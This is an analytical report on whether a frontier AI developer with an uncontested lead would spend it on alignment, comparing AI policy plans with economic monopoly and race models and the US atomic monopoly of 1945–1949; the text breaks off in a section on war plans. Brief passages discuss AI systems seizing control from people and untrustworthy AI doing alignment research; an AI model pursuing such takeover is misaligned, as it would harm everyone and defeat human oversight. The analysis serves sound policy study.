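# What holders of past technology monopolies did with their uncontested lead

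## The claim that an uncontested lead will be spent on safety

An uncontested lead is a period in which one actor has a technology and no rival can match it. The United States held such a lead in atomic weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and AT&T held one over most American telephone service for much of the twentieth century. Companies in the United States and China are now competing to build superintelligence, AI that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody has a reliable way to make such systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Work on that problem, called alignment research, takes time, and a developer with a competitor a few weeks behind has little to spare. Some writers on AI policy therefore suggest that a leader with no close rival could slow down and finish the safety work before building anything more powerful.

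The claim assumes that a lead gives its holder time and that the holder will use that time for safety. The first assumption can be true even if the second is false. People dispute whether a lead gives much time, since a rival who steals the leader's software can erase the lead overnight. If it does, how the holder uses the time depends on how organisations behave when competitive pressure eases. Governments and companies have been in that position before.

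### Three versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had spent a year on alignment research at OpenAI, made the case for a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The essay's central forecast is an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems take over AI research and go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in perhaps less than a year. Developers now steer their models largely by having people rate the outputs. Aschenbrenner expects this to break down once the raters can no longer judge the outputs, such as when a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented and someone has to say whether the code hides a security hole. Developers would need new methods in the months when their systems were changing fastest, and most of the research would have to come from AI systems whose honesty nobody could yet check.

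A developer with a two-year lead could stop for six months during this period, or move a large share of its computing power from making systems more capable to alignment research, and still finish ahead, whereas a developer two months ahead would fall behind if it stopped for that long. Aschenbrenner calls using the lead this way "cashing in" part of it, and lists other uses for the time, such as building defences against new weapons and letting the people in charge make slower, better decisions. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could also offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for rules against the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner bases this on the precedent of nuclear weapons, where the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for an international nonproliferation regime, and describes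 it as the only path "that's been shown to work".

Aschenbrenner is not very confident that the leader would behave this way. In the same essay, he complains that, as of June 2024, no AI company had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and that their safety committees were "pretty meaningless". He expected the government to take charge instead. He also describes many other uses for a lead. He argues that a lead of a year or two on superintelligence could bring a military advantage as decisive as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, and he wants the United States to build AI for its defence.

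Aschenbrenner argues that fear would almost certainly make a country rush if a rival were two months behind. That may well be right, but it does not follow that a country without that fear would be careful, because it might rush for other reasons.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts responses to that risk by the political will each needs and the lead time each provides. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months to use. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power, and in Plan E, hardly anyone works specifically on safety. Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI systems seizing control from people at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E.

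The difference between those two numbers can't be attributed to time alone, because political will and lead time fall together down the list. A world that has agreed on a ten-year slowdown already cares a great deal about safety. The estimates therefore don't show how much ten years would help someone with no particular wish to spend them on safety.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later wrote a research roadmap for Plan C that makes its assumption about the leader explicit. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they suppose that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead and that its leadership would make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Even this company leans towards pressing on, and makes its systems more capable until they could do both AI research and safety work without people. It then pauses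 and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to take over that work. It keeps a little of the lead in reserve because the AI systems will need some time of their own afterwards. Greenblatt and Larsen offer this as advice on using limited resources, but they expect what happens in practice to be much less reasonable.

Both also wrote, with four others, *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The six do not expect whoever wins the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down unilaterally, so *AI 2040* recommends a deal instead of relying on the leader. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Developers make all AI research public so that governments can see the work and enforce limits, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Superintelligence arrives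 in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, it would have come in 2030 without the two governments' intervention.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner called hopes of a safety treaty fanciful, arguing that either side could break out of one too easily and gain too much by doing so. The idea of slowing down has since gained support inside the industry. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026.

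If the time for safety work comes from a deal instead of a lead, people still have to decide how to use it. The summary of Daniel Kokotajlo's interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the years before 2040 as "a cautious decade spent solving alignment". It also describes a decade of extraordinary economic growth in which only 8 per cent of Americans are still in paid work by the mid-2030s, so alignment would have to compete with much else for attention. The AI Futures Project distinguishes between carrying out its plan, which it recommends, and the plan's later effects, which it predicts. It is not obvious whether the caution is a recommendation or a prediction.

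Nobody in this group asserts outright that a leader will spend its lead on safety, but any plan built on a lead has to assume it. The assumption is plausible because an AI developer would be among the victims of its own worst accident, so self-interest alone ought to make it careful once nobody is chasing it. But the other things a leader could do with its lead may be very valuable to it. The AI Futures Project pictures a handful of people, possibly one person, with sole command of superintelligent systems for some months, and some of their options amount to taking over the world.

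### Five uses of a lead

Safety competes with other uses of a holder's time and money, and giving those uses fixed names makes the historical cases easier to compare.

- Buildup is spending on more of the technology, or on more powerful versions of it. For a nuclear power this means more bombs and bigger ones; for an AI company, larger data centres and more capable models.
- Safety engineering is design work that makes accidents less likely or less harmful. Alignment research belongs here.
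- Control covers the rules and institutions that decide who may hold or use the technology, at home or internationally. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China is an example.
- Exclusion means using a lead to keep others from entering the field or from connecting to the holder's system.
- Idleness is doing little with the lead. Economists speak of slack, meaning resources or effort that an organisation could use but that no pressure forces it to use well, and an idle holder lets its slack go to waste.

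The hope about AI depends most directly on safety engineering. Control supports that hope only sometimes, since a rule about who commands a weapon may not make it less likely to go off by accident. The categories also overlap. An agreement that forbids everyone but the leader to own a technology is both control and exclusion, and a holder may defend exclusion as a safety measure, sometimes sincerely. One way to test that defense is to ask whether the holder looked for a less restrictive way to prevent the harm it feared.

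A past monopoly supports the hope that an AI leader would spend its lead on safety if the holder began safety engineering on its own initiative, during the lead, and gave up some buildup to fund it. The case weakens that hope if the holder waited for an accident, an outside order, or the return of a rival. A large safety budget is weak evidence by itself, because a rich holder can spend more on everything.

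### Monopoly and the end of a race

A race can end without leaving anyone a monopoly. When one side reaches the goal first, or its rival collapses or gives up, that side no longer faces pressure from the rival, but others may still have the technology. A monopoly can also arise without much of a race.

The two conditions probably affect safety in different ways. A monopolist usually has both money and time, because its customers have nowhere else to go or its government regards the technology as the foundation of its power. Fear of losing that position can push it towards buildup or exclusion. An organisation that has won its race has plenty of time, but the legislature may begin to question its budget if the rival was the reason for it. Applying a finding about one condition to the other therefore requires further argument.

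The AI plans also describe different conditions. Aschenbrenner's healthy lead and Greenblatt's Plan C are temporary monopolies in which a competitor is still trying to catch up, so some of the pressure remains. The slowdown in *AI 2040* removes much of the pressure by agreement while more companies reach the frontier, so it is closer to the end of a race. The debate over whether to centralise AI development in a single project concerns something nearer to a true monopoly.

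### The choice of cases

Most of the evidence comes from five historical cases. The last concerns two signals-intelligence agencies, Britain's GCHQ and the American National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes making and breaking codes.

| Holder and period | Technology | Why the pressure was low | Who else was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–1949 | Atomic bomb | No other country had one | The Soviet Union, at work on its own bomb |
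| AT&T, until its breakup in 1984 | Telephone network | It had a regulated monopoly over most service | Small telephone companies and outside equipment makers |
| NASA, after 1969 | Crewed spaceflight | The United States had reached the Moon first | A Soviet space programme that carried on |
| US nuclear forces, after 1991 | Nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union had dissolved | Russia, with a large arsenal |
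| GCHQ and the NSA, from the early 1970s | Cryptography | Outsiders did not know what the agencies knew | University and company researchers |

This report uses these five cases because each holder went for years without close pressure from a rival, failures of the technology could do serious harm (or the holder said they could), and enough documents are now open to follow the decisions. Aschenbrenner's own appeal to nuclear history is a further reason to include the atomic bomb. The cases are not a random sample, and there is no list of all past technological leads to draw one from.

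Selecting holders this way skews the sample. All five are American or British, and all are very large organisations. A well-documented holder is also more likely than an ordinary one to have had something go badly wrong, because many of the best documents come from official inquiries, which tend to follow disasters. A company that quietly spent an uncontested decade making its product safer may have left no records for historians to study.

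Five cases are too few to estimate probabilities, so even if three of the five holders neglected safety, that would not mean an AI developer has a 60 per cent chance of doing the same. One clear case of neglect is enough, however, to show that a lack of rivals does not automatically lead to safety work, and a clear case of a holder doing that work would show that it is possible. The cases are most useful for following the sequence of events: who first raised a danger, who had the authority to act on it, what other work was set aside to address it, and how long that took.

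Comparing a holder's conduct before and after it gained a rival helps a little. The United States, for instance, made atomic bombs both before and after it had a nuclear rival, and many of the same people were in charge. But the rival's arrival was never the only change. By then designers had learned more, budgets had changed, and the weapons were different. Formal models of races and studies covering many firms can give a better idea of what is typical, but they are further removed from technologies that could kill on a large scale.

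The leads also differ in length. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, longer than the one to three years of Greenblatt's Plan B and many times the two to nine months of Plan C. If a holder neglected safety even with years to work on it, that is a bad sign for plans that depend on using a few months well. A holder that turned to safety only in its tenth year would give little reason to expect those plans to work.

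## What economic models predict a monopolist will invest in

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether a firm without rivals has more reason to improve its technology than a firm with many. Most of their models concern inventions that make a product cheaper to produce, and they leave out accidents. They are still a good place to start because they quantify what a monopolist gains from each way of spending its money, and those gains change a great deal once a rival could take its lead.

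### The replacement effect

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor in a competitive industry. He assumed that no other firm could enter the monopolist's market or come up with the invention.

Suppose buyers will take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 60 to make. The monopolist's profit is (P − 60) × Q, or (40 − Q) × Q, which is largest when Q is 20. It charges 80, makes 20 on each unit and earns 400. An invention then cuts the unit cost to 50. Profit becomes (50 − Q) × Q, the best output is 25, the price is 75 and the monopolist earns 625. The invention adds 225 to its profit, so the monopolist will pay at most 225 for it.

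Now suppose that many firms make the product at a cost of 60. Competition pushes the price down to 60, buyers take 40 units, and nobody earns a profit. An inventor who patents the cheaper process would like to charge 75, but buyers can still get the product from other firms for 60. The inventor therefore sells 40 units at just under 60, making a profit of about 10 on each, or 400 in total. The whole 400 is a gain, because the inventor earned nothing before.

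The monopolist values the same invention less because the new profit replaces the 400 it was already earning with the old process. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the research on competition and innovation, calls this the "replacement effect", a term it takes from the economist Jean Tirole.

The effect is largest in absolute terms for big inventions. If the invention cut the unit cost to 10, anyone who owned it would charge 55 and earn 2,025, and the old process could not compete at that price. The monopolist would gain 1,625 and a newcomer 2,025, a difference equal to the old profit. Proportionally, though, the effect is strongest for small improvements. A newcomer values the big invention about 1.25 times as much as the monopolist does, and the smaller one almost 1.8 times as much. This is discouraging for safety engineering, much of which consists of small improvements.

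Arrow's result covers cheaper ways of making the same product. It can fail for new products, because a monopolist that sells both the old and the new version can set the two prices together. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, showed that a monopolist can gain more than a competitive firm would from adding a cheaper, lower-quality version. But earlier work they discuss found that a secure monopolist gains no more than a newcomer would when the new version is better than the old one. A safer version is a better one, at least to buyers who care about safety, so Arrow's pessimistic result still applies.

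### Paying to keep a rival out

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that only the monopolist can invent. In their model, the incumbent and a newcomer both spend money on research, and whoever spends more gets the patent. With the numbers above, a newcomer that won the patent would charge just under 60 and earn at most 400. The incumbent could not match that price without losing money, so its profit would fall to zero. If the incumbent won, it would earn 625. The incumbent is therefore willing to spend up to 625 on research and the newcomer no more than 400, so the incumbent wins the patent and keeps its monopoly.

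| Who is considering the invention | Profit with it | Profit without it | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | 625 | 400 | 225 |
| Inventor in a competitive industry | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Monopolist whose rival would otherwise get it | 625 | 0 | 625 |

The secure monopolist and the threatened one have the same size, costs and customers, so the threat of entry alone accounts for the almost threefold difference in what they will pay.

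Arrow wrote that a temporary monopoly, which new firms could end with inventions of their own, was "more nearly competitive than monopolistic". The leads in Aschenbrenner's and Greenblatt's plans are temporary in this sense, and so was the American atomic monopoly. The holder of a temporary lead has a strong reason to spend on whatever a rival might use to overtake it, which favours buildup and exclusion. It has no such reason to spend on safety engineering unless a rival might overtake it with a safer product.

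The threat can even lead an incumbent to pay for something it has no use for. A second process that also makes the product for 60 would save the incumbent nothing, but a newcomer using it would push the price down to 60 and eliminate the incumbent's profit of 400. The incumbent would therefore gain by buying the process for anything less than 400 and never using it. This is one possible motive for the inventions that AT&T shelved.

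Pre-emption of this kind requires strong conditions. Gilbert explains that the firm that spends most must be nearly certain to win, and the patent must close off every other way into the market. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) adds that the winner must be unable to sell the patent afterwards. A newcomer with the patent could earn 400 by competing, but the incumbent would pay up to 625 for it, so both would be better off with a sale. Salant concluded that if firms can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research than the incumbent always wins the race. This objection applies less to governments, which rarely sell each other a military lead.

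### Large firms and uncertain inventions

Joseph Schumpeter had argued for large firms in 1942 on the grounds that they have steadier money for research and can keep more of the benefit. Suppose the process that cuts the unit cost to 50 can't be patented or licensed. A firm with a tenth of the competitive market sells 4 units and saves 40, but it loses that gain once other firms copy the process and the price falls to 50. A secure monopolist gains 225 and keeps it, because it has no rivals to copy the process. Arrow accepted that this protection from copying was the only reason monopoly might give a stronger incentive to invent.

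This result is the most encouraging for anyone who hopes a leader will invest in safety. Knowledge of how to prevent accidents is often easy to copy, so a firm with many competitors may leave the research to others, whereas a monopolist would get the full benefit of its own research.

According to Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter*, Schumpeter believed that monopolists keep innovating because the threat of new inventions "disciplines before it attacks". His example was the Aluminum Company of America, which kept innovating to remain a monopoly. By 1929 the inflation-adjusted price of its aluminium had fallen to 8.8 per cent of the 1890 level, and its yearly output had grown from 30 metric tons to 103,400. Monopoly profits could pay for such research, but the motive was still fear of losing the monopoly.

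Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in 1983 with a model in which spending more on research raises a firm's chance of making the discovery in any given month but never guarantees it. The incumbent keeps its old profit until some firm succeeds, so it loses part of that profit if it succeeds early. The challenger earns nothing while it waits, so it has more reason to hurry. Reinganum proved that the incumbent spends less on research than the challenger when the invention is big enough to make the old technology irrelevant. A later version with many challengers and a series of inventions gave the same result.

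In some models, however, an incumbent whose lead is under threat invests more than its challengers. Gilbert notes that the incumbent can invest more than twice as much as a challenger in constructed examples where the old technology remains a close substitute for the new. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* finds that an incumbent invests more than any outsider if it can commit to its research spending in advance and anyone is free to join the race.

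A long lead can also make a firm relax. In some of the models that Gilbert surveys, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader carries on as if it were alone. In Ulrich Doraszelski's 2003 simulations, a firm's past research improves its present chances of success, and a leader with a large stock of knowledge may then cut its spending, which gives the others a chance to catch up. None of these models includes safety, so they cannot predict whether such a leader would spend the money it saves on preventing accidents or waste it, as an organisation with slack might.

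### Safety as a kind of quality

Economic models can treat safety as a quality of the product, like comfort or durability. Michael Spence analysed how a monopolist chooses quality in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975).

Suppose a safety feature adds 5 to the cost of each unit, and the monopolist charges everyone the same price. The firm bases its decision on how much more it could charge without losing sales, which depends on the marginal buyer, the one who is only just willing to buy. If that buyer would pay 3 more for the feature, the firm leaves it out, even if buyers would pay 10 more on average. If the marginal buyer would pay 8 more and the average buyer only 4, the firm adds it, although it costs more than it is worth to buyers as a whole.

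A monopolist may therefore supply too much safety or too little. A hospital needs a reliable telephone line far more than most customers do, but it will subscribe anyway, so its needs have little influence on a company trying to attract one more household. An airline without competitors might instead spend more on reassuring nervous people than its regular passengers would want, because the nervous may be the ones who are undecided about flying.

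To correct the error, a regulator would have to know the average buyer's valuation, which it cannot infer from prices. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation might have advantages. It lets a firm earn only a set percentage on its invested capital, so the firm has a reason to invest more. If better quality requires more equipment, quality improves as well.

Mussa and Rosen found in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) that a monopolist selling several grades of the same product almost always offers lower quality than competing firms would. The monopolist makes the cheap grades worse so that customers who can afford the best grade will not settle for less. If safety is one of the differences between grades, the firm has a reason to leave it out of the cheap ones.

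Monopoly profit could favour safety in one way, by giving the monopolist something to lose in an accident. Suppose each year brings a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would wipe out the industry's profit for that year. A monopolist earning 400 would pay up to 40 a year to remove the risk, while competitive firms that earn nothing have no profit to protect. This incentive exists only if an accident would cost the monopolist its profit. But a monopoly's customers have nowhere else to go after an accident, and a government that considers a weapon indispensable may well keep it after one has gone off by mistake.

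If a feature protects the factory's neighbours rather than the product's buyers, and the buyers do not care about the neighbours, neither the marginal nor the average buyer will pay anything for it. A monopolist and a competitive firm will therefore both leave it out. The neighbours may still be better off next to a monopolist, but only because it makes 20 units where competitive firms would make 40.

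A monopolist will take its neighbours into account if a court makes it pay for damage to them, or if a regulator requires a feature that protects them. Arrow pointed out that fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires, and a company that expects the government to cover its losses has a similarly weakened motive to prevent them. Nuclear weapons do not have buyers in the ordinary sense. The people near a bomber base bear much of the risk of an accident, but they do not decide what the weapons designers work on.

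### A race in which everyone can lose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in which a disaster hurts the developer as badly as everybody else. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters. When it is small, a team gains more by taking risks than by being good at its work.
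- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, also from 0 to 1.

The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works as intended, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which differ by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The laggard therefore has no reason to lower its safety to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, and still win.

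With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. A lead of 0.25 lowers that risk to 50 per cent, and with a lead of 0.5 the leader can take every precaution. Adding teams makes a close race more likely. When µ is 0.5 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 83 per cent with two teams and 92 per cent with five.

In this model the more capable team can always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a variable called decisiveness. A side whose performance is better by 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and about 73 per cent when it is 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the better side always wins and the formula Δ/e applies again. Races are usually safer when luck matters more, because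 cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that two sides that can see each other's progress compete less if they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety if they are close.

Their model is less reassuring when the losing side can also cause a disaster, for instance with a test that goes wrong. Each side is then less careful, because its caution puts only itself at a disadvantage in the race, while the other side shares the benefit. Even a leader with enough time to be careful may be harmed by the laggard's haste.

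Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an illustration. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of being behind can explain the rush before 1961, but it less easily explains the buildup afterwards. The government had already started some of those programmes and may have wanted a large force for other reasons.

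In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe asked when states would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard uses the risky technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A longer lead can therefore make a race more dangerous, at least until the laggard is too far behind to have a realistic chance. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to stay a year or two ahead of China, which is a capable competitor and, in his essay, a hostile one.

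### Whether the leader wants safety

In all these race models, the leader itself wants safety, because disaster is its worst outcome and the only drawback of precautions is that they slow it down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals would immediately choose complete safety, because it has no other use for its effort.

Suppose we change the model slightly, so that the leader believes that taking no precautions would cause a disaster with probability d, and that it could gain v, measured as a share of the prize, by putting the same effort into buildup or something else it wants. Safety is then worth investing in only if d is greater than v. A leader who thinks the danger is 5 per cent and values the other project at a tenth of the prize will spend nothing on safety, however far ahead it is. The leader may also be wrong about the danger, and without safety research it might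 not find out.

History can help test the assumption that leaders in a technology race want safety and only the race prevents it. If that is true, the United States should have been more careful with its atomic bombs during its monopoly than after the Soviet test. If it wanted something else more than safety, the monopoly would have made little difference to how safe its bombs were.

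## How the United States built up its atomic stockpile, 1945 to 1949

The United States used its atomic monopoly mainly to make more bombs, though the stockpile hardly grew for more than a year after the war. The government then repaired its plants and tested better designs, and it had roughly 170 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

### The number of bombs

Few Americans knew at the time how many atomic bombs the country had. In January 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, asked in a speech whether it had five, fifty or five hundred. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said that only the atomic energy commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others could answer.

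The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, about fifty times that of the Nagasaki bomb.

| Year | Bombs | Increase on the year before | Combined force (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | – | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
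| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 37 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 120 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 129 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 139 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 403 | 49.95 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 328 | 72.80 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 534 | 339.01 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 719 | 2,879.99 |

Other sources give 11 bombs for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948, 235 for 1949 and 369 for 1950. These figures appear in the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard reference work on American historical statistics, gives the same figures.

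The two series probably don't conflict. For every year from 1945 to 1959, the higher figure is the average of the official figures for two consecutive years, rounded up where necessary. For example, 110 is halfway between 50 and 170, and 32 is just above the midpoint of 13 and 50. It looks as though the NRDC read the official figures as mid-year counts and used them to estimate the totals for December. That would make sense, because the government's fiscal year then ended on 30 June, and a letter from the Department of Energy (2017) labels the figures from 1962 onwards as counts at the end of fiscal years. The figure for 1945 must be an exception, since nobody had tested an atomic bomb by that June. If the others are mid-year counts, the 1949 count of 170 bombs dates from two months before the Soviet test.

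Some older estimates are wrong. In the 1980s, before the government had released its full series of stockpile figures, Norris, Cochran and Arkin estimated the stockpile at seven hundred weapons by 1950, more than twice the official number.

The US stockpile grew by 168 bombs during the monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, and by 999 in the four years after it, from 1949 to 1953. Proportional growth was higher in the first period, 85-fold compared with not quite sevenfold, but mostly because the stockpile started from two bombs.

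The Soviet test had little effect on the stockpile's growth at first. The stockpile grew by 120 bombs in 1949, the last year of the monopoly, by 129 in 1950 and by 139 in 1951. Production rose faster than the stockpile did. The Department of Energy lists 123 bombs built in 1949 and 264 in 1950, but also 135 retirements in 1950, a category that includes bombs withdrawn for conversion. Much of the extra production probably replaced old models.

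Large plants take years to build, so the bombs of 1950 and 1951 came mostly from decisions the government made during its monopoly. The Savannah River site in South Carolina was chosen after the Soviet test, and its reactors only began making plutonium between 1953 and 1955. The test had a clearer effect on the power of the weapons. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the stockpile's total explosive power rose almost 700-fold between 1949 and 1955.

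### Seven bombs, none of them assembled

On 1 January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bomb programme from the Army. On 3 April, twenty months into the American nuclear monopoly, its chairman, David Lilienthal, and the other commissioners went to the White House to give Truman a short report on what they had found. According to *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal supplied the figure aloud. There were probably enough parts for seven bombs, but none was assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the military had not finished training its own. The news visibly shocked Truman.

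The official count of bombs for 1946 is nine, and the tests at Bikini Atoll that July used up two. If both numbers are right, the United States had added no usable bombs in the nine months before Lilienthal's visit.

One reason was that most of the scientists who had built the wartime bombs had left Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. They had made each bomb more or less by hand and left behind thousands of detailed reports, but no production lines or printed manuals. In the type of bomb used at Nagasaki, shaped blocks of explosive called lenses squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The scientists had designed these lenses largely by trial and error. Their successors did not know whether lenses cast at a new site in California would behave like the old ones, or whether the old ones had been reliable. Hewlett and Duncan describe the laboratory's work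 in 1946 as "spiritless make-work".

The plutonium came from three reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which were wearing out. Each was a large block of graphite with aluminium tubes through it that held the uranium fuel. The graphite had swollen in use and bent the tubes, and engineers feared they would soon be unable to push the fuel through them. Early in 1946 the Army shut down the oldest reactor to keep it in reserve and ran the other two at reduced power.

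This threatened even the country's existing bombs. A bomb of this type needed an initiator, a small device that released neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction. The initiators contained polonium, which also came from Hanford and loses half its strength in about twenty weeks. Hanford therefore had to keep running just to keep the existing bombs usable.

Uranium ore was scarce too. Most of it came from one mine in the Belgian Congo, which had nearly run out of ore it could reach without sinking a new shaft. Hanford's chemical plants made the shortage worse by extracting the plutonium from used fuel and sending the uranium to underground waste tanks.

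The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, worked very well. But the only bomb that used uranium-235 was the Hiroshima type, which wasted most of it. The United States therefore had a steady supply of uranium-235 but was short of plutonium, which it could use efficiently.

Hewlett and Duncan worked for the Commission, which had an interest in showing that the program was already in poor condition when it took over. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project for the Army, blamed the Commission for some of the delays, and the Commission's production chief blamed the Army. The worn reactors and the missing assembly teams are harder to dispute than who was at fault.

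### Repairs and the Sandstone tests

The Commission began with weapons. In March 1947 its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, ranked reviving the weapons work at Los Alamos as its first task. Second was a chemical process called Redox for recovering uranium from used fuel, and third was new reactors at Hanford. Research reactors ranked well below these.

Carleton Shugg, a manager from the wartime shipyards, took charge of Hanford that September with orders to multiply its plutonium output within five years. The workforce grew from 3,000 to 5,000 in October. The project might include up to five reactors and was likely to become the largest the federal government had ever undertaken in peacetime.

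The old reactors were in better shape than the engineers had feared. Crews replaced damaged tubes, and operators found that running the graphite hotter reversed some of its swelling. The reserve reactor resumed operation in 1948. The first of the new reactors did not start up until October 1949, after the Soviet test, so the new construction at Hanford contributed no plutonium to the bombs built during the monopoly.

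Better bomb designs contributed a great deal to the buildup. The United States tested three in April and May 1948 at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, in a series called Sandstone. In the Nagasaki bomb, a heavy metal shell had rested directly against the plutonium. The new designs left a gap so that the shell was already moving fast when it struck, just as a swung hammer hits harder than one pressed against a nail. They also used uranium-235 from Oak Ridge, either mixed with plutonium or by itself. The three explosions had the force of about 37,000, 49,000 and 18,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 21,000 for the Nagasaki bomb.

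The Commission could now make roughly twice as many bombs from the same amount of material. It used most of this gain to make more bombs rather than more powerful ones. Between 1947 and 1949, the stockpile grew to thirteen times its size, while the average bomb became only about a quarter more powerful.

Some safety work accompanied the buildup. Los Alamos scientists had been testing by hand how much uranium or plutonium they could bring together before a chain reaction began, and an accident in 1946 killed one of them and injured several others. Groves then ordered laboratories to get approval before any such experiment, and by the summer of 1947 Los Alamos had a building for doing the work by remote control. These measures were safety engineering in the sense used here, but they protected the staff and followed a death.

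### The 98 per cent figure

On 21 July 1948 Truman met his advisers to decide whether the military should take custody of the bombs. According to Lilienthal's diary, Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, argued that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was going to weapons, and that this made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Truman replied that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it would wipe out women, children and unarmed people.

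Royall was arguing for military custody, and the figure is probably too high, because the Commission was also paying for particle accelerators, medical research and work on nuclear power. In 1947 one laboratory for power reactors was expected to cost more than $40 million, about twice the estimate for the Sandstone tests. The accounts can't be divided cleanly, since the same plants could supply both bombs and research reactors.

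Even so, weapons clearly had priority. In April 1947 the Commission and the service secretaries advised Truman to limit other uses of uranium-235 and plutonium to essential research that might improve the production of materials and weapons. So some of the spending that Royall left out of his 98 per cent would also have supported the buildup.

### How long people thought the monopoly would last

Groves thought in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed it had little good uranium ore and that its industry was not capable of building one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the wartime research, had told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that a country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years. Other scientists on the project made similar guesses.

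The intelligence agencies' estimates fell in between. In 1946, American intelligence estimated that the first Soviet bomb would appear between 1950 and 1953. By July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest possible.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. It had found more uranium than Groves expected, much of it in eastern Germany, and spies at Los Alamos had passed it the design of the Nagasaki bomb. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion on 3 September. On 20 September, before all of its analysts had learned of the test, the CIA issued another report giving mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

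A monopoly holder who expects a long lead can wait for better methods, and Groves gave advice of this kind in September 1947. He wanted ten times as many bombs, but the wartime process wasted so much ore that he suggested keeping the military's requirements to a minimum until the more efficient Redox process was ready. This would have made sense if the monopoly had lasted another fifteen years, but it ended in less than two.

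### War plans and preventive war

In September 1945, the United States had enough material for one or two bombs. That month, the Army Air Forces sent Groves a request for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, with a map of the Soviet Union attached.

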